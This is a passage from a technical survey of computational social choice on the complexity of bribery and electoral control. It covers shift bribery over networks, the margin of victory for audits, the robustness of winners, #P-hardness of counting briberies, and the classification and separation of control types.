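All these models assume that a bribe changes only the vote of the person who takes it. Hota, Bandopadhyay and Dey (2025), in *Shift Bribery over Social Networks*, drop this assumption. In their model, moving p up s places in one voter's ranking also moves p up in the ranking of each voter that person influences, by s times the strength of the influence. The effect does not spread further.

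When voters influence one another, the problem is NP-complete even with only two candidates and unit prices. Without influence, the briber would pay as many voters as p needs for a majority. Hota and colleagues reduce from Dominating Set, which asks whether a network has k points such that every other point is linked to at least one of them. Each of the n points becomes a voter, and n − 1 voters with no links are added. All 2n − 1 voters initially prefer the rival, and p needs n votes to win. For example, three voters in a line come with two unlinked voters, and paying the middle voter of the line gives p three votes out of five. In general, the briber can win with k payments exactly when k points dominate the original network. But if everyone influences everyone else with strength 1, the problem is in P under plurality when prices rise in proportion to the number of places p is moved up.

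## Bribing to make a candidate lose, and counting briberies

A briber may only want to keep one candidate from winning, whoever wins instead. Researchers call this destructive bribery, and they call bribery to make a given candidate win constructive. If the briber can make the same changes in both cases, destructive bribery is not much harder than constructive bribery, because the briber can work out the cost of making each of the other candidates a joint winner and choose the cheapest. It is often much easier, because a constructive briber has to get the preferred candidate to at least tie with every rival, while a destructive briber needs only one rival to tie with the current winner. Unless otherwise noted, the election below starts with a single winner, and the briber succeeds if that candidate loses or has to share first place.

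### The margin of victory

The margin of victory is the smallest number of votes that would have to change to alter the result. Computing it amounts to solving destructive bribery in which every voter has the same price, but it is usually election auditors who want to know the margin. In the United States, auditors compare a random sample of electronic votes with paper records to detect faulty or hacked voting machines. If the margin is large, only a large number of errors could have changed the winner, so a small sample is enough. Xia (2012), in *Computing the Margin of Victory for Various Voting Rules*, points out that hardness is therefore desirable in research on bribery but undesirable in research on audits.

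Under plurality, the margin is half the gap between the top two candidates, rounded up if necessary. The margin is less obvious under instant-runoff voting, or Hare's rule. Rivest, Shen and Xia (2011), in *Complexity of Computing the Margin of Victory for Various Voting Rules*, give an example with 29 voters, of whom 10 rank A > B > C, 15 rank B > A > C and 4 rank C > A > B. B wins under both rules. Under plurality, three of B's supporters must switch to A for B to lose. Under instant runoff, C is eliminated first and C's four votes go to A, so B wins 15 to 14 and one switch is enough.

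The gap in the last round can also be a misleading guide to how many votes must change to alter the result. In the 2011 election for the Australian seat of Balmain, 2,477 votes separated the last two candidates, a Green and a Liberal, so reversing that round would have required changing 1,239 votes. But only 775 votes had separated the Greens from Labor in an earlier round, and changing 388 votes there would have been enough.

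Xia settled the complexity of the margin for most common rules. The problem is to decide whether the margin is at most k.

| Rule | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Plurality, veto, Borda and all other scoring rules | P |
| Approval voting, Bucklin, plurality with runoff | P |
| Maximin, Copeland | NP-complete, but in P for each fixed k |
| Instant runoff, ranked pairs | NP-complete even for k = 1 |

(Ranked pairs accepts the results of head-to-head contests from the most to the least decisive, skipping any that would create a cycle.)

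Constructive bribery is NP-complete for Borda and approval voting, but the margin is easy to compute. When the algorithm tests a rival a against the winner b, the best votes to change are those that favour b over a the most, and the best new vote puts a first and b last. In the five-voter election under Borda, b leads a by 11 points to 10. Voter v5, who ranks b > c > a > p, gives b two points more than a. Changing this vote to a > p > c > b puts a ahead by 12 to 8, so the margin is 1.

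Under maximin, a rival's score depends on its contests with everyone else, so comparing two candidates is not enough. Xia reduces from Exact Cover by 3-Sets, with 3K elements and K votes to change. Each triple has a voter who ranks the rival c above the triple's three elements and below all the others. Changing a vote that already ranks c above an element does not help c against that element, so c can tie with the winner only if at least K − 1 of the changed votes ranked each element above c. This means no element can belong to two of the triples whose votes are changed, and K triples that do not overlap form an exact cover.

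For instant runoff, the proof reduces from the single-manipulator problem, which is NP-complete. It takes an election with n − 1 voters and adds a new candidate d and n voters who rank d first. If one of d's supporters defects, d still reaches the last round but can lose there to one particular candidate. Finding a vote for the defector that makes d lose is equivalent to the manipulator's problem.

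Magrino, Rivest and Shen had conjectured this hardness in *Computing the Margin of Victory in IRV Elections* (2011), but their program still computed the margins of 24 out of 25 American instant-runoff elections. It failed to finish the last within 12 hours. A later program took under two seconds for each of the 25. *Computing the Margin of Victory in Preferential Parliamentary Elections* (Blom, Stuckey and Teague, 2017) uses such computations as the basis for auditing Australian parliamentary elections.

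Xia also estimates how large margins usually are. If n voters draw their rankings independently from a fixed distribution in which every ranking is possible, the margin under any of these rules is, with high probability, either on the order of √n or proportional to n. It is on the order of √n when all rankings are equally likely, which means roughly a thousand votes in an election with a million voters.

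### Unseating a winner with swaps

A careless voter is more likely to swap two neighbouring candidates than to corrupt a whole ballot, as a faulty machine may. Shiryaev, Yu and Elkind studied such swaps in *On Elections with Robust Winners* (2013). They define the robustness radius of an election as the smallest number of swaps after which the winner no longer wins alone. Computing it is the same as solving destructive swap bribery at unit prices.

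This problem is in P for every scoring rule. The algorithm again takes one rival a at a time. In each vote, the only useful swaps move b down or a up. For each number of swaps, the algorithm tries every way of dividing them between the two kinds of move and records the most they can reduce b's lead over a. It then goes through the votes one by one, keeping the smallest lead achievable with each total number of swaps. It does no harm if a third candidate overtakes b along the way, since b still loses.

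In the five-voter election under Borda, b leads a by 11 points to 10. Swapping the two in v3 puts a ahead by 11 to 10, so the robustness radius is 1.

The same swap unseats b under the Condorcet rule, because a now beats b by 3 to 2. Making a candidate the Condorcet winner with the fewest swaps is NP-complete, as Dodgson's rule illustrates, but a Condorcet winner loses that status by failing to win just one contest. The difficulty of unseating a candidate also depends on whether the briber must prevent a tie for first place. Shiryaev and colleagues let all candidates win if there is no Condorcet winner. Under that convention, a briber who had to stop a candidate from even sharing first place would need to make some other candidate the Condorcet winner, which would be as hard as computing Dodgson scores.

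With arbitrary prices, destructive swap bribery is NP-complete for k-approval if k is part of the input, even with two voters. Shiryaev and colleagues conjectured that it is also hard for Borda and for k-approval with any fixed k ≥ 2. For fixed k, the conjecture is false unless P equals NP, because an algorithm can try all C(m, k) sets of approved candidates in each vote, record the lowest price of each possible change in b's lead over a, and combine the votes as before. This argument does not settle the Borda case, where the cheapest way to move a candidate may depend on which of many sets of rivals it passes.

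The robustness radius also gives a way to compare voting rules. With 100 voters and ten candidates, some Borda elections have a radius of at least 400. In one, every voter ranks the winner first, half rank the other nine candidates in one order, and half rank them in the reverse order. The winner leads each rival by 500 points. A swap reduces a given lead by at most 1 point, except that at most one swap per vote can reduce it by 2, so closing the lead takes at least 400 swaps.

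Under plurality, 88 swaps are always enough. Some rival is in one of the top two places in at least 12 votes, so 12 swaps give that rival at least 12 first places. The winner then has at most 88, and another 76 swaps bring that down to 12.

These figures describe the most robust election possible under each rule. Shiryaev and colleagues note that Procaccia and co-authors had earlier reached the opposite conclusion because they considered the least robust election and measured the share of random swaps that would leave its result unchanged. By that measure, plurality does well and Borda badly.

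### Moving the winner down

In most destructive problems, only the goal changes and the briber's options stay the same. *Algorithms for Destructive Shift Bribery* (Kaczmarczyk and Faliszewski, 2018) also changes the options, letting the briber move the despised candidate down, as a negative campaign might. If the briber could still only move that candidate up, bribery could not make a winner lose under any monotonic rule.

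| Rule | Moving p up to make p win | Moving the winner down to unseat it |
|---|---|---|
| k-approval | P | P |
| Bucklin | P | P |
| Borda | NP-complete | P |
| Maximin | NP-complete | P |
| Copeland | NP-complete | NP-complete |

Under Borda, moving the winner down j places reduces its lead over a given rival by j points, or by j + 1 if it passes that rival. An algorithm can therefore go through the votes one at a time and compute the lowest price of each total reduction, whatever the prices are. In one of Kaczmarczyk and Faliszewski's examples, d has 9 points and a has 6. Moving d down two places in the vote d > a > b > c takes two points from d and gives one to a, which leaves them tied at 7.

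The result for Maximin is more surprising, because the margin-of-victory problem is NP-complete for it. But moving d down changes only the head-to-head contests that involve d. The algorithm only has to guess two candidates, the one whose score will catch up with d's and the one against whom d will do worst. It then tabulates the cheapest way to move d below each of them in a given number of votes.

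Under Copeland, d loses a point only if enough voters rank a particular opponent above d, so the briber must track every candidate d passes. The hardness proof reduces from Clique. To test whether a network contains three nodes all linked to one another, the proof makes every node and every link a candidate. Candidate d beats each node by three votes and each link by one, and leads the runner-up by six points. For each link, a voter ranks d first, then the link's two endpoints, then the link itself.

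The budget pays for moving d down nine places in total, or three places in each of three of these votes. If the three links form a triangle, d passes each of its nodes twice and each of its links once. Each pass reduces d's margin over that candidate by two votes, so d loses six contests and ties with the runner-up. If the links do not form a triangle, d passes fewer than three nodes twice and stays ahead.

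### How many briberies succeed

The robustness radius is a worst-case measure, so it does not distinguish an election in which one particular swap would make the winner lose from one in which almost any swap would. Boehmer, Faliszewski and colleagues (2020), in *On the Robustness of Winners*, therefore ask what fraction of the elections at swap distance exactly r from the original a candidate wins. If all those elections are equally likely, the candidate loses with probability one minus this fraction.

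In the five-voter election, each voter has three pairs of neighbours, so there are 15 elections at distance 1. At distance 2 there are 115. Either one voter has changed by two swaps, which can happen in five ways for each voter, or two voters have each changed by one, which can happen in nine ways for each of the ten pairs. Under Borda, the results are as follows:

| Distance | Elections | b wins alone | a and b tie | a wins alone |
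|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 115 | 72 | 19 | 24 |

If ties count as wins, b's probability of winning is 87% after one swap and 79% after two.

The total number of elections at a given distance is easy to compute, but the number of them that a given candidate wins is not. The class #P contains the problems of counting the solutions to NP problems, and a #P-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in #P. Counting can be hard even if finding one solution is easy. For example, a matching in a network is a set of links with no shared endpoints. Finding a matching with k links is in P, but counting these matchings is #P-complete.

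Boehmer and colleagues use this fact to prove that counting swap briberies is #P-hard for plurality at unit prices, although deciding whether one exists is in P. Their reduction turns the nodes of a network into candidates. The network has two sides, U and V, with n nodes each, and links only between the sides. Every candidate has n first places except a, who has n − k, and b, who has n + k. For p to win with n first places, b has to lose k of its first places.

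Each of these k points must move from b to a node u, then to a linked node v, and then to a, which takes one swap in each of three votes. Only one vote allows a point to move from b to a given u, and only one allows a point to move from a given v to a, so the links used share no endpoints. Blocking candidates in the next places of every vote rule out other routes. With exactly 3k swaps, the elections that p wins correspond one to one to the matchings with k links, so counting one set also counts the other.

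With the other combinations at unit prices, the results are:

| Problem | Plurality, deciding | Plurality, counting | Borda, deciding | Borda, counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap bribery | P | #P-hard | NP-complete | #P-hard |
| Constructive shift bribery | P | P | NP-complete | #P-hard |
| Destructive shift bribery | P | P | P | #P-hard |

The last row shows why testing one rival at a time does not work for counting. An algorithm can count the ways a given rival catches the winner, but adding these numbers for all rivals counts an election twice if two rivals catch up at once. Correcting for this would mean considering every possible group of rivals.

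For Borda, the destructive problem is harder than the constructive one when the parameter is r, the number of places moved. If p can win by moving up r places, at most r rivals have to be considered, and counting the briberies is FPT. A winner who moves down can lose to any of many rivals, and Boehmer and colleagues prove that counting in this case is hard for the counting version of W[1]. They knew of no earlier election problem whose destructive version was harder.

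Counting becomes even harder when swaps can be free. Under plurality with arbitrary prices, counting swap briberies is #P-hard even for a single voter, because it includes counting the complete rankings that agree with a partial one. With unit prices, counting under plurality is fixed-parameter tractable (FPT) in the number of voters.

### Testing how robust winners are

Random sampling can estimate a probability without an exact count. Boehmer and colleagues took 800 artificial elections, each with ten candidates and 100 voters, and excluded those with tied winners. They measured distance from the original election as a share of the 4,500 swaps it takes to reverse every vote. At each of 20 distances, they drew 500 random elections and recorded how often each candidate won. They defined robustness as the smallest distance at which the original winner's probability of winning fell below 50%.

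Borda winners were usually more robust than plurality winners. The most common threshold under Borda was 0.45, while the thresholds under plurality were spread much more evenly. A plurality winner has the most first places to lose, and a rival who is second in many votes can overtake after a few swaps. In one election, the candidate with by far the highest Borda score finished seventh under plurality but became the most likely winner at a distance of about 0.1.

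The winner's lead predicted robustness poorly. Among plurality elections with a lead of ten votes, the threshold ranged from 0.1 to 0.4. One winner with a lead of only three votes was still more likely than not to win at distances up to 0.35.

*A Quantitative and Qualitative Analysis of the Robustness of (Real-World) Election Winners* (Boehmer, Bredereck and colleagues, 2022) explains why the margin of victory can miss such differences. Suppose 50 voters rank a first and 49 rank b first. The plurality margin is 1 wherever a's supporters rank b. But if they all rank b second, one swap is enough for b to win, while if they all rank b last, one of them has to move b from the bottom to the top.

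For real elections, they replaced each vote with a random one, with rankings closer to the original more likely. A noise level of 0 leaves the votes unchanged, and a level of 1 makes all rankings equally likely. In between, the expected number of swaps grows in proportion to the level. The threshold is now the noise level at which the original winner's probability of winning falls below 50%.

| Data | Elections | Typical robustness | Fragile cases |
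|---|---|---|---|
| Formula 1, 1981–2018 | 38 seasons | Average threshold 0.36 | Eight seasons below 0.1 |
| Polish city councils, 2014 | 1,317, of which 124 tied | Average threshold 0.78 | Seven below 0.2 |
| UK general elections, 1974–2019 | 12 | Ten at 0.9 or above | February 1974, at 0.07 |

If each Formula 1 race is treated as a voter ranking the drivers, the 2007 champion, who won by one point, would have lost the title with probability 22% after an average of five random swaps across the whole season. The 1994 champion won eight races, came second in two, and did not finish or did not take part in the other six. Ten of the 12 single swaps that involved him would have made the runner-up champion, because a driver who has mostly come first has little room to move up, so most swaps move him down.

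In the political elections, each constituency counts as one voter who ranks the parties by their local result, and the party with the most first places wins. In February 1974, Labour won 301 seats and the Conservatives 297. With an expected total of about 13 swaps across the 635 constituencies, Labour would have had an 11.7% chance of losing its lead. One could have identified this election as close from the seat counts alone, but across the Polish councils the correlation between a party's lead in seats and its threshold was only 0.48.

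These probabilities depend on treating every swap of neighbours as equally likely. Boehmer and colleagues acknowledge that two drivers who finished close together are more likely to have changed places than two who finished far apart. The same is true of parties, because a few hundred voters can change their order in a marginal seat but not in a safe one.

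## Control: changing who runs and who votes

In control, the chair changes the list of candidates or the list of voters, whereas bribery changes the votes themselves. The voters' rankings stay the same, except that deleted candidates drop out of them. In the five-voter election under plurality, p has one first place, and a and b have two each. If the chair deletes both a and b, then v1, v2 and v4 all have p on top, and p beats c by 3 to 2. Deleting only one candidate doesn't make p win. Without a, b beats p by 3 to 2. Without b, a has three votes, and p and c have one each. Deleting c leaves the count unchanged because nobody ranks c first.

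### Seven ways to interfere

Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick defined seven types of control in 1992, all aimed at making p win. Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Rothe (2005), in *Anyone but Him*, added the destructive versions, in which the chair wants to stop a candidate d from winning.

1. Adding candidates: the chair brings in candidates from a pool of spoilers, whom the voters have already ranked.
2. Deleting candidates: the chair removes at most k candidates. A destructive chair may not delete d itself, since that would make the problem trivial.
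3. Adding voters: the chair registers at most k voters from a pool of unregistered ones.
4. Deleting voters: the chair removes at most k voters.
5. Partition of candidates: the chair splits the candidates into two groups. The first group holds a preliminary election, and its winners face the whole second group in a final.
6. Run-off partition of candidates: both groups hold preliminary elections, and the winners meet in a final.
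7. Partition of voters: the chair splits the voters into two groups, each of which holds a preliminary election with all the candidates. The winners meet in a final.

Everyone votes in the final, and in types 5 and 6 everyone also votes in the preliminaries. The 1992 paper put no limit on the number of added candidates, although it limited how many candidates could be deleted and how many voters could be added or deleted. Later papers introduced a limited version of adding candidates and kept the unlimited one for comparison.

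Faliszewski and colleagues match several of these types with familiar practices. Get-out-the-vote drives add voters, while polling on a holiday or in a place reachable only by car deletes them. Drawing district boundaries to suit one party partitions them. Hemaspaandra and colleagues mention a lecturer who hands out course evaluations on a day when the unhappiest students are absent.

The partition types need a rule for ties in the preliminaries. Under "ties promote" (TP), all the tied winners go to the final. Under "ties eliminate" (TE), a candidate goes to the final only by winning alone.

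The choice between TE and TP can decide the election. In the five-voter election, the chair can put a, b and p in a preliminary and send c straight to the final. Candidates a and b tie in the preliminary with two votes each. Under TE, neither advances, and c wins unopposed even though no voter ranks c first. Under TP, a and b join c in the final, and b wins with three votes.

Partitioning the voters can also make p win. If v4 votes alone, p wins that part, and a and b tie in the other. Under the ties-eliminate rule (TE), p is then the only finalist, but under the ties-promote rule (TP), a and b also advance and p loses the final.

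### Immune, vulnerable and resistant

A voting rule is immune to a type of constructive control if the chair can never use it to turn a candidate who is not the sole winner into the sole winner. It is immune to a type of destructive control if the chair can never use it to stop a sole winner from being the sole winner. If control can sometimes succeed, the rule is vulnerable when a polynomial-time algorithm can decide whether control can succeed in a given election, and resistant when this decision is NP-hard.

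The table gives results for three rules in the unique-winner model, with no limit on how many candidates can be added. I stands for immune, V for vulnerable and R for resistant. "Win" means making p the sole winner, and "lose" means preventing d from being the sole winner. About a third of the results come from the 1992 paper, and Hemaspaandra and colleagues proved the rest.

| Rule and aim | Adding candidates | Deleting candidates | Partition or run-off partition of candidates | Adding or deleting voters | Partition of voters |
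|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality, win or lose | R | R | R | V | V (TE), R (TP) |
| Condorcet, win | I | V | V | R | R |
| Condorcet, lose | V | I | I | V | V |
| Approval, win | I | V | V (TE), I (TP) | R | R |
| Approval, lose | V | I | I | V | V |

The tie rule makes no difference for Condorcet voting, because a Condorcet winner never shares first place.

Most of the pattern follows from how a change affects the scores. Under plurality, adding or deleting a voter changes only one candidate's score. To make p the sole winner by deleting voters, the chair removes supporters of each rival until that rival is behind p, and adding up the fewest deletions needed for each rival gives the minimum overall. Removing a candidate, however, redistributes that candidate's votes among the others, and the effect depends on who else is still running.

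Under approval voting, by contrast, control by deleting candidates is easy and control by adding voters is hard. A candidate's approvals do not depend on who else runs, so the chair can make p win by deleting every rival with at least as many approvals as p. But a voter may approve of many candidates, so adding a voter who helps p may help several rivals too. Condorcet voting behaves similarly, since the contest between two candidates does not depend on the others, but each voter takes part in every contest.

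Destructive voter control is easy for all three rules because the chair needs only one rival to keep d from winning. Under Condorcet voting, the chair finds the rival who comes closest to tying d and deletes just enough voters who prefer d to that rival. In the five-voter election, b beats a by 3 to 2, so deleting v3, v4 or v5 leaves them tied and b is no longer the Condorcet winner.

### Why some control can never succeed

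Under Condorcet and approval voting, a candidate who wins alone still wins alone after some rivals leave. A Condorcet winner still beats everyone who remains, and an approval winner still has the most approvals. Under plurality, a sole winner can lose when a rival leaves. If three voters rank x > y > z, two rank y > z > x and two rank z > y > x, then x wins alone with three votes, but if z leaves, y beats x by 4 to 3.

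The property makes a rule immune to constructive control by adding candidates. Suppose p is the sole winner after the chair adds some spoilers. By the property, p must still be the sole winner if the spoilers are removed. Removing them restores the original election, so p had already won before the chair added anyone.

The destructive immunities follow in the same way. If d is the sole winner, d stays the sole winner no matter which rivals the chair deletes. If the chair partitions the candidates, each election d takes part in, whether preliminary or final, includes all the voters and some of the original candidates, so d wins it alone.

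Undoing a successful deletion gives a successful addition with the opposite aim, so the first two columns of the table mirror each other for Condorcet and approval voting. It also means that no ordinary rule can be immune to every type of control. Under any rule that elects a lone candidate, the chair can make p win by deleting every other candidate, if the limit k allows it.

Approval voting is immune to constructive partition of candidates only under TP, where a candidate with the most approvals always reaches the final. Under TE, two such candidates can eliminate each other. For example, suppose one voter approves of a, b and p, and another approves of only a and b. If the chair puts a and b in a preliminary, they tie and are eliminated, so p wins. In general, if p isn't already the sole winner, the chair puts all of p's rivals in the preliminary. This works exactly when at least two rivals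 tie for the highest score among them.

### Plurality with added or deleted candidates

Hemaspaandra and colleagues use a single construction to prove that plurality is resistant to destructive candidate control. They reduce from Hitting Set, the NP-complete problem of deciding, given a family of n sets over m elements, whether some k elements include at least one from every set. Vertex Cover is the special case in which every set has two elements.

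The elements become candidates, alongside p and a rival r. With 2n(k + 1) written as N, the votes are as follows:

- N + 2(m − k) + 4 voters rank r first and p second.
- N + 5 voters rank p first and r second.
- For each set, 2(k + 1) voters rank the elements of that set first, then r.
- For each element, two voters rank it first, then p.

At the start only p and r are running, and the elements are spoiler candidates that the chair can add. Each set's voters support r until the chair adds an element of that set. Each added element also takes two votes from p. The chair therefore must choose a few elements that include at least one from every set.

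In a small example, the elements are 1, 2 and 3, the sets are {1, 2} and {2, 3}, and k = 1. Element 2 alone hits both sets. N = 8, so 16 voters put r first and 13 put p first. Each of the two sets has four voters, and each of the three elements has two voters.

| Spoilers added | r | p | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 19 | r |
| 1 | 20 | 17 | r |
| 2 | 16 | 17 | p |
| 1 and 3 | 16 | 15 | r |
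| 1, 2 and 3 | 16 | 13 | r |

No element has enough votes to win. Adding element 1 leaves r with the four voters for {2, 3}. Adding elements 1 and 3 takes all the sets' voters away from r, but p loses four votes and finishes one vote behind. In general, if the added elements miss even one set, r keeps 2(k + 1) extra votes, more than p could save by having fewer spoilers in the race.

The same table covers both aims, because p is the sole winner whenever r is not. It also settles destructive control by deletion. If all five candidates are running and the chair may delete m − k = 2 of them to stop r, the chair succeeds only by deleting 1 and 3, which leaves the election in the third row of the table. The construction does not prove resistance to constructive deletion, since a chair who wants p to win could delete r. Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick proved resistance in that case in 1992.

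For the types of control that partition the candidates, the chair puts p, r and the hitting set in the preliminary, where r loses. Conversely, if a partition stops r, then r failed to win alone against some set of candidates with everyone voting. That set must contain p and a hitting set of at most k elements.

### Approval voting with added voters

For approval voting, Hemaspaandra and colleagues reduce from Exact Cover by 3-Sets, where K triples must be chosen to cover 3K elements. The candidates are the elements and p. The K − 2 registered voters approve of every element but not of p. Each triple becomes an unregistered voter who approves of p and the triple's three elements. The chair may add K of these unregistered voters.

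If the chair adds j voters, p has j approvals. An element in exactly one of those voters' triples has K − 1 approvals, so p can be the unique winner only if j = K. Then p has K approvals, and an element in two of the triples would have at least K. The K triples must therefore be disjoint, which makes them an exact cover.

For K = 3 there are nine elements and one registered voter. If the chair adds the voters for {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} and {7, 8, 9}, p has three approvals and every element has two. If the chair adds the voter for {3, 4, 7} instead of the one for {7, 8, 9}, elements 3 and 4 also have three approvals, so p only ties with them.

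Deleting voters is hard for a similar reason. The voter for each triple approves of only its three elements, and other voters bring p and all the elements to equal scores. The chair may delete K voters, and each element has to lose an approval. The reduction for approval bribery is nearly the same, except that a bribed voter can also add to p's score.

### Partition of voters and a corrected proof

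Under plurality, partition of voters is the only type of control for which the tie rule determines whether the system is vulnerable or resistant. With TE, each half of the electorate sends at most one candidate to the final, so an algorithm can go through every possible pair of finalists. Suppose the chair wants to stop d from winning, and the two strongest rivals, x and y, together have at least as many first places as d. The chair puts all of x's supporters in one half with an equal number of d's supporters, so that x and d tie and are both eliminated. In the other half, d has no more votes than y, so d misses the final.

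With TP, any number of candidates can tie and advance, so the chair can in effect choose who runs in the final. In the Hitting Set example, the chair can form one group of voters from one supporter each of p and element 2. Both candidates tie and advance, r wins the other group, and p wins the final by 17 votes to 16. The NP-hardness proof uses a restricted form of Hitting Set in which r always reaches the final.

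One result in the table, that approval voting is vulnerable to destructive partition of voters under TP, depended on a faulty proof for almost two decades. The algorithm looks for two rivals, a and b, such that a can beat d in one half and b can beat d in the other. Kerstin Neu found an election on which the algorithm failed, and Hemaspaandra and colleagues published a correction in March 2026.

Their own counterexample has seven voters. Two approve of a and d, three approve of b and d, one approves of only a, and one approves of a and b. Candidate d leads with five approvals, while a and b have four each. The chair can group the two voters who approve of a and d with the voter who approves of only a, so that a beats d by 3 to 2. In the other group, b beats d by 4 to 3, so d is eliminated.

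The old algorithm missed this partition because it required each of the two rivals to have a voter who approved of that rival and neither of the other two candidates, and no voter approves of b alone. The corrected test allows a voter who approves of both a and b to take the place of the missing voter. The problem is still in P, so the table did not change.

### Rules that resist more types

There are 11 constructive and 11 destructive types of control, counting the limited and unlimited versions of adding candidates separately, as well as the two tie rules. Plurality resists 16 of the 22. It is vulnerable to both the constructive and destructive forms of adding voters, deleting voters, and partition of voters under TE.

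For 15 years, nobody found a natural voting rule that resisted all the constructive types of control and whose winners were easy to compute. Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and colleagues (2007) then proved, in *Copeland Voting Fully Resists Constructive Control*, that Copeland voting is such a rule for every rational α strictly between 0 and 1, where α is the number of points each candidate gets for a tied head-to-head contest. Their results hold in both winner models.

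| Aim and type of control | α = 0 or 1 | 0 < α < 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Win, unlimited adding of candidates | V | R |
| Win, all other types | R | R |
| Lose, all types of candidate control | V | V |
| Lose, all types of voter control | R | R |

The first row depends on α because α sets the number of points for a tie. When α is 0 or 1, p gets either a full point or nothing from a contest with a spoiler. A spoiler who gives p nothing can only hurt p. A spoiler who gives p a full point never helps an existing rival more than it helps p, although the spoiler may itself finish ahead of p. So the chair can add every spoiler who gives p a full point, then keep removing those who finish ahead of p until none do. Each removal takes a full point from p and no more than that from anyone else, so a spoiler who is ahead of p would stay ahead however many others were removed, and the chair loses nothing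 by removing it. When α is strictly between 0 and 1, a tie with a spoiler gives p part of a point, while some rivals may gain a full point and others none, and choosing the spoilers becomes hard.

Destructive candidate control is easy under Copeland because a candidate's score is the sum of points from separate head-to-head contests. To let a rival x catch the targeted candidate d by deletion, the chair calculates, for each other candidate y, how many more points d gets against y than x does. Deleting the candidates with the largest differences is best, and the chair can try each x in turn. Plurality resists all seven types of destructive control to which Copeland is vulnerable, so Faliszewski and his co-authors use an existing technique for merging voting rules to combine the two into a rule that resists all 22 types of control.

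Sincere-strategy preference-based approval voting resists more types of control than either plurality or approval voting. Voters rank the candidates and approve of those above a cutoff in their ranking. If a change in the candidates leaves a voter approving of everyone or of nobody, the rule moves the cutoff so that the voter approves of the top-ranked candidate but not the last-ranked one. Deleting candidates can therefore create new approvals, much as it moves first places under plurality, while the approvals make voter control hard. Erdélyi, Nowak and Rothe proved in 2009 that this rule resists 19 of the 22 types of control, including all the constructive ones.

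Ranked pairs is also broadly resistant to control. Parkes and Xia showed in 2012 that adding or deleting candidates or voters is NP-hard under this rule, whether the aim is to make a candidate win or to prevent a candidate from winning. They compared it with Schulze's rule, which several organisations use for internal elections. Schulze's rule rates each chain of head-to-head victories by its weakest victory, and puts x ahead of y if the strongest chain from x to y is stronger than the strongest chain from y to x. Menton and Singh found in 2013 that Schulze's rule resists fewer types of control than the most resistant rules.

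These totals give every type of control the same weight, which seems hard to justify. A rule that resists run-off partition but not the deletion of voters would offer little protection where voter suppression is the main danger. Some of the types are also the same problem under two names.

### When two types are the same problem

*Search versus Decision for Election Manipulation Problems* (Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Menton, 2012) shows that destructive partition of candidates and destructive run-off partition always have the same answer in the nonunique-winner model, where the chair wants to stop a candidate d from even sharing first place.

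Under TP, either kind of partition can stop d exactly when d is not a winner in some set of candidates that includes it. The chair can then make that set a preliminary group, which eliminates d. If no such set exists, d is a winner of every election it enters, so it survives the preliminary and wins the final. Under TE, the condition is that d fails to win alone in some set that includes it. In both cases, it doesn't matter whether the remaining candidates hold their own preliminary.

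In the five-voter election, b is at least a joint plurality winner of every set of candidates that includes b, so no partition of the candidates eliminates b under TP. Under TE, however, the chair can put a, b and p in the same group, where b ties with a and is eliminated.

Counting each of the 22 types once per winner model gives 44 problems, which form 946 pairs. Only 322 pairs can be compared, because both problems must take the same input. Adding voters can't be compared with deleting voters, for example, because only adding requires a list of unregistered voters. Carleton, Chavrimootoo and colleagues (2022), in *Separating and Collapsing Electoral Control Types*, prove that the two problems are equal under every voting rule based on rankings in exactly seven of these pairs. Six of the seven are the pairs formed by four problems, destructive partition and run-off partition under TE in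 each winner model, which all share the condition that d fails to win alone in some set. The seventh pairs the same two kinds of partition under TP in the nonunique-winner model.

In the unique-winner model, one of the 22 control types duplicates another, so researchers had been proving some results twice, and some counts of resistant types were slightly too high. Without the duplicate, plurality resists 15 of 21 types rather than 16 of 22. Copeland also resists 15 of 21 when α is strictly between 0 and 1. It is vulnerable to the duplicated type, so removing the duplicate leaves its count of resistances at 15.

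Two types of control differ if there is an election where one succeeds and the other fails. An election with a single voter, who ranks a > b, separates every constructive partition type from every destructive one, since a wins under any partition. Other pairs needed a computer search, and some of the elections it found have as many as 18 voters or seven candidates.

Particular voting rules can have further equalities. Carleton and colleagues find none for plurality, 14 for approval voting and one for veto. Most of the approval cases reflect immunity. If a type of control can never unseat a sole winner, the answer depends only on whether d was the sole winner to begin with, so any two such types have the same answer.

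In veto elections with at least three candidates, partition of voters under TE can always eliminate d. The chair picks any two rivals of d, x and y, and puts everyone who vetoes y in one group and the remaining voters in the other. Nobody in the first group vetoes x, and nobody in the second vetoes y, so d cannot be the sole winner of either group. In the five-voter election, the chair can stop b by separating v3 and v5, who veto p, from the other three voters, who veto c. Both preliminaries then end in ties, so no candidate reaches the final.

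*Axiomatic Tools for Separating Electoral Control Types, with Applications to Concrete Systems* (Chavrimootoo, Clingerman and colleagues, 2026) replaces many of these case-by-case searches with general theorems. One is that a constructive type never equals a destructive type under any voting rule. The proof needs only an election with one candidate and one voter, where the chair can change nothing. Exactly one aim then succeeds, the constructive one if the candidate wins and the destructive one if the candidate loses. Another theorem is that, for control by adding or deleting, the two winner models give the same problem exactly when the rule never elects more than one candidate.

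The June 2026 paper applies the theorems, together with computer searches, to seven rules: Copeland, Llull's version of it, Schulze, ranked pairs, Bucklin, fallback voting, and a form of range voting in which voters score the candidates. It adds 1,901 separations and 64 equalities, 55 of them for ranked pairs and nine for Schulze.

Ranked pairs has so many equalities because the version in the paper never elects more than one candidate, so neither the winner model nor the tie rule makes any difference. The pairs of control types that differ only in these respects, together with the duplicates among the destructive partition types, total 62, which is the 55 new equalities plus the seven universal ones. The August 2026 revision still lists the exact relation as open for nine pairs under Copeland, Llull and Schulze.

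### Knowing that control is possible without knowing how

Two control problems can have the same answer on every input and still require different actions from the chair. A chair who knows that some set of candidates defeats d must put that set in the preliminary group under ordinary partition, but can put it in either group under run-off partition. The 2012 paper on search and decision is mainly about the gap between knowing that an attack exists and finding it.

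When control works by adding or deleting, a chair who can quickly decide whether a successful plan exists can also quickly find one. For example, suppose the chair can quickly decide whether deleting k voters is enough. The chair then tries removing each voter in turn and checks whether k − 1 further deletions would be enough. If so, that voter belongs to a successful plan, and repeating the step finds the rest.

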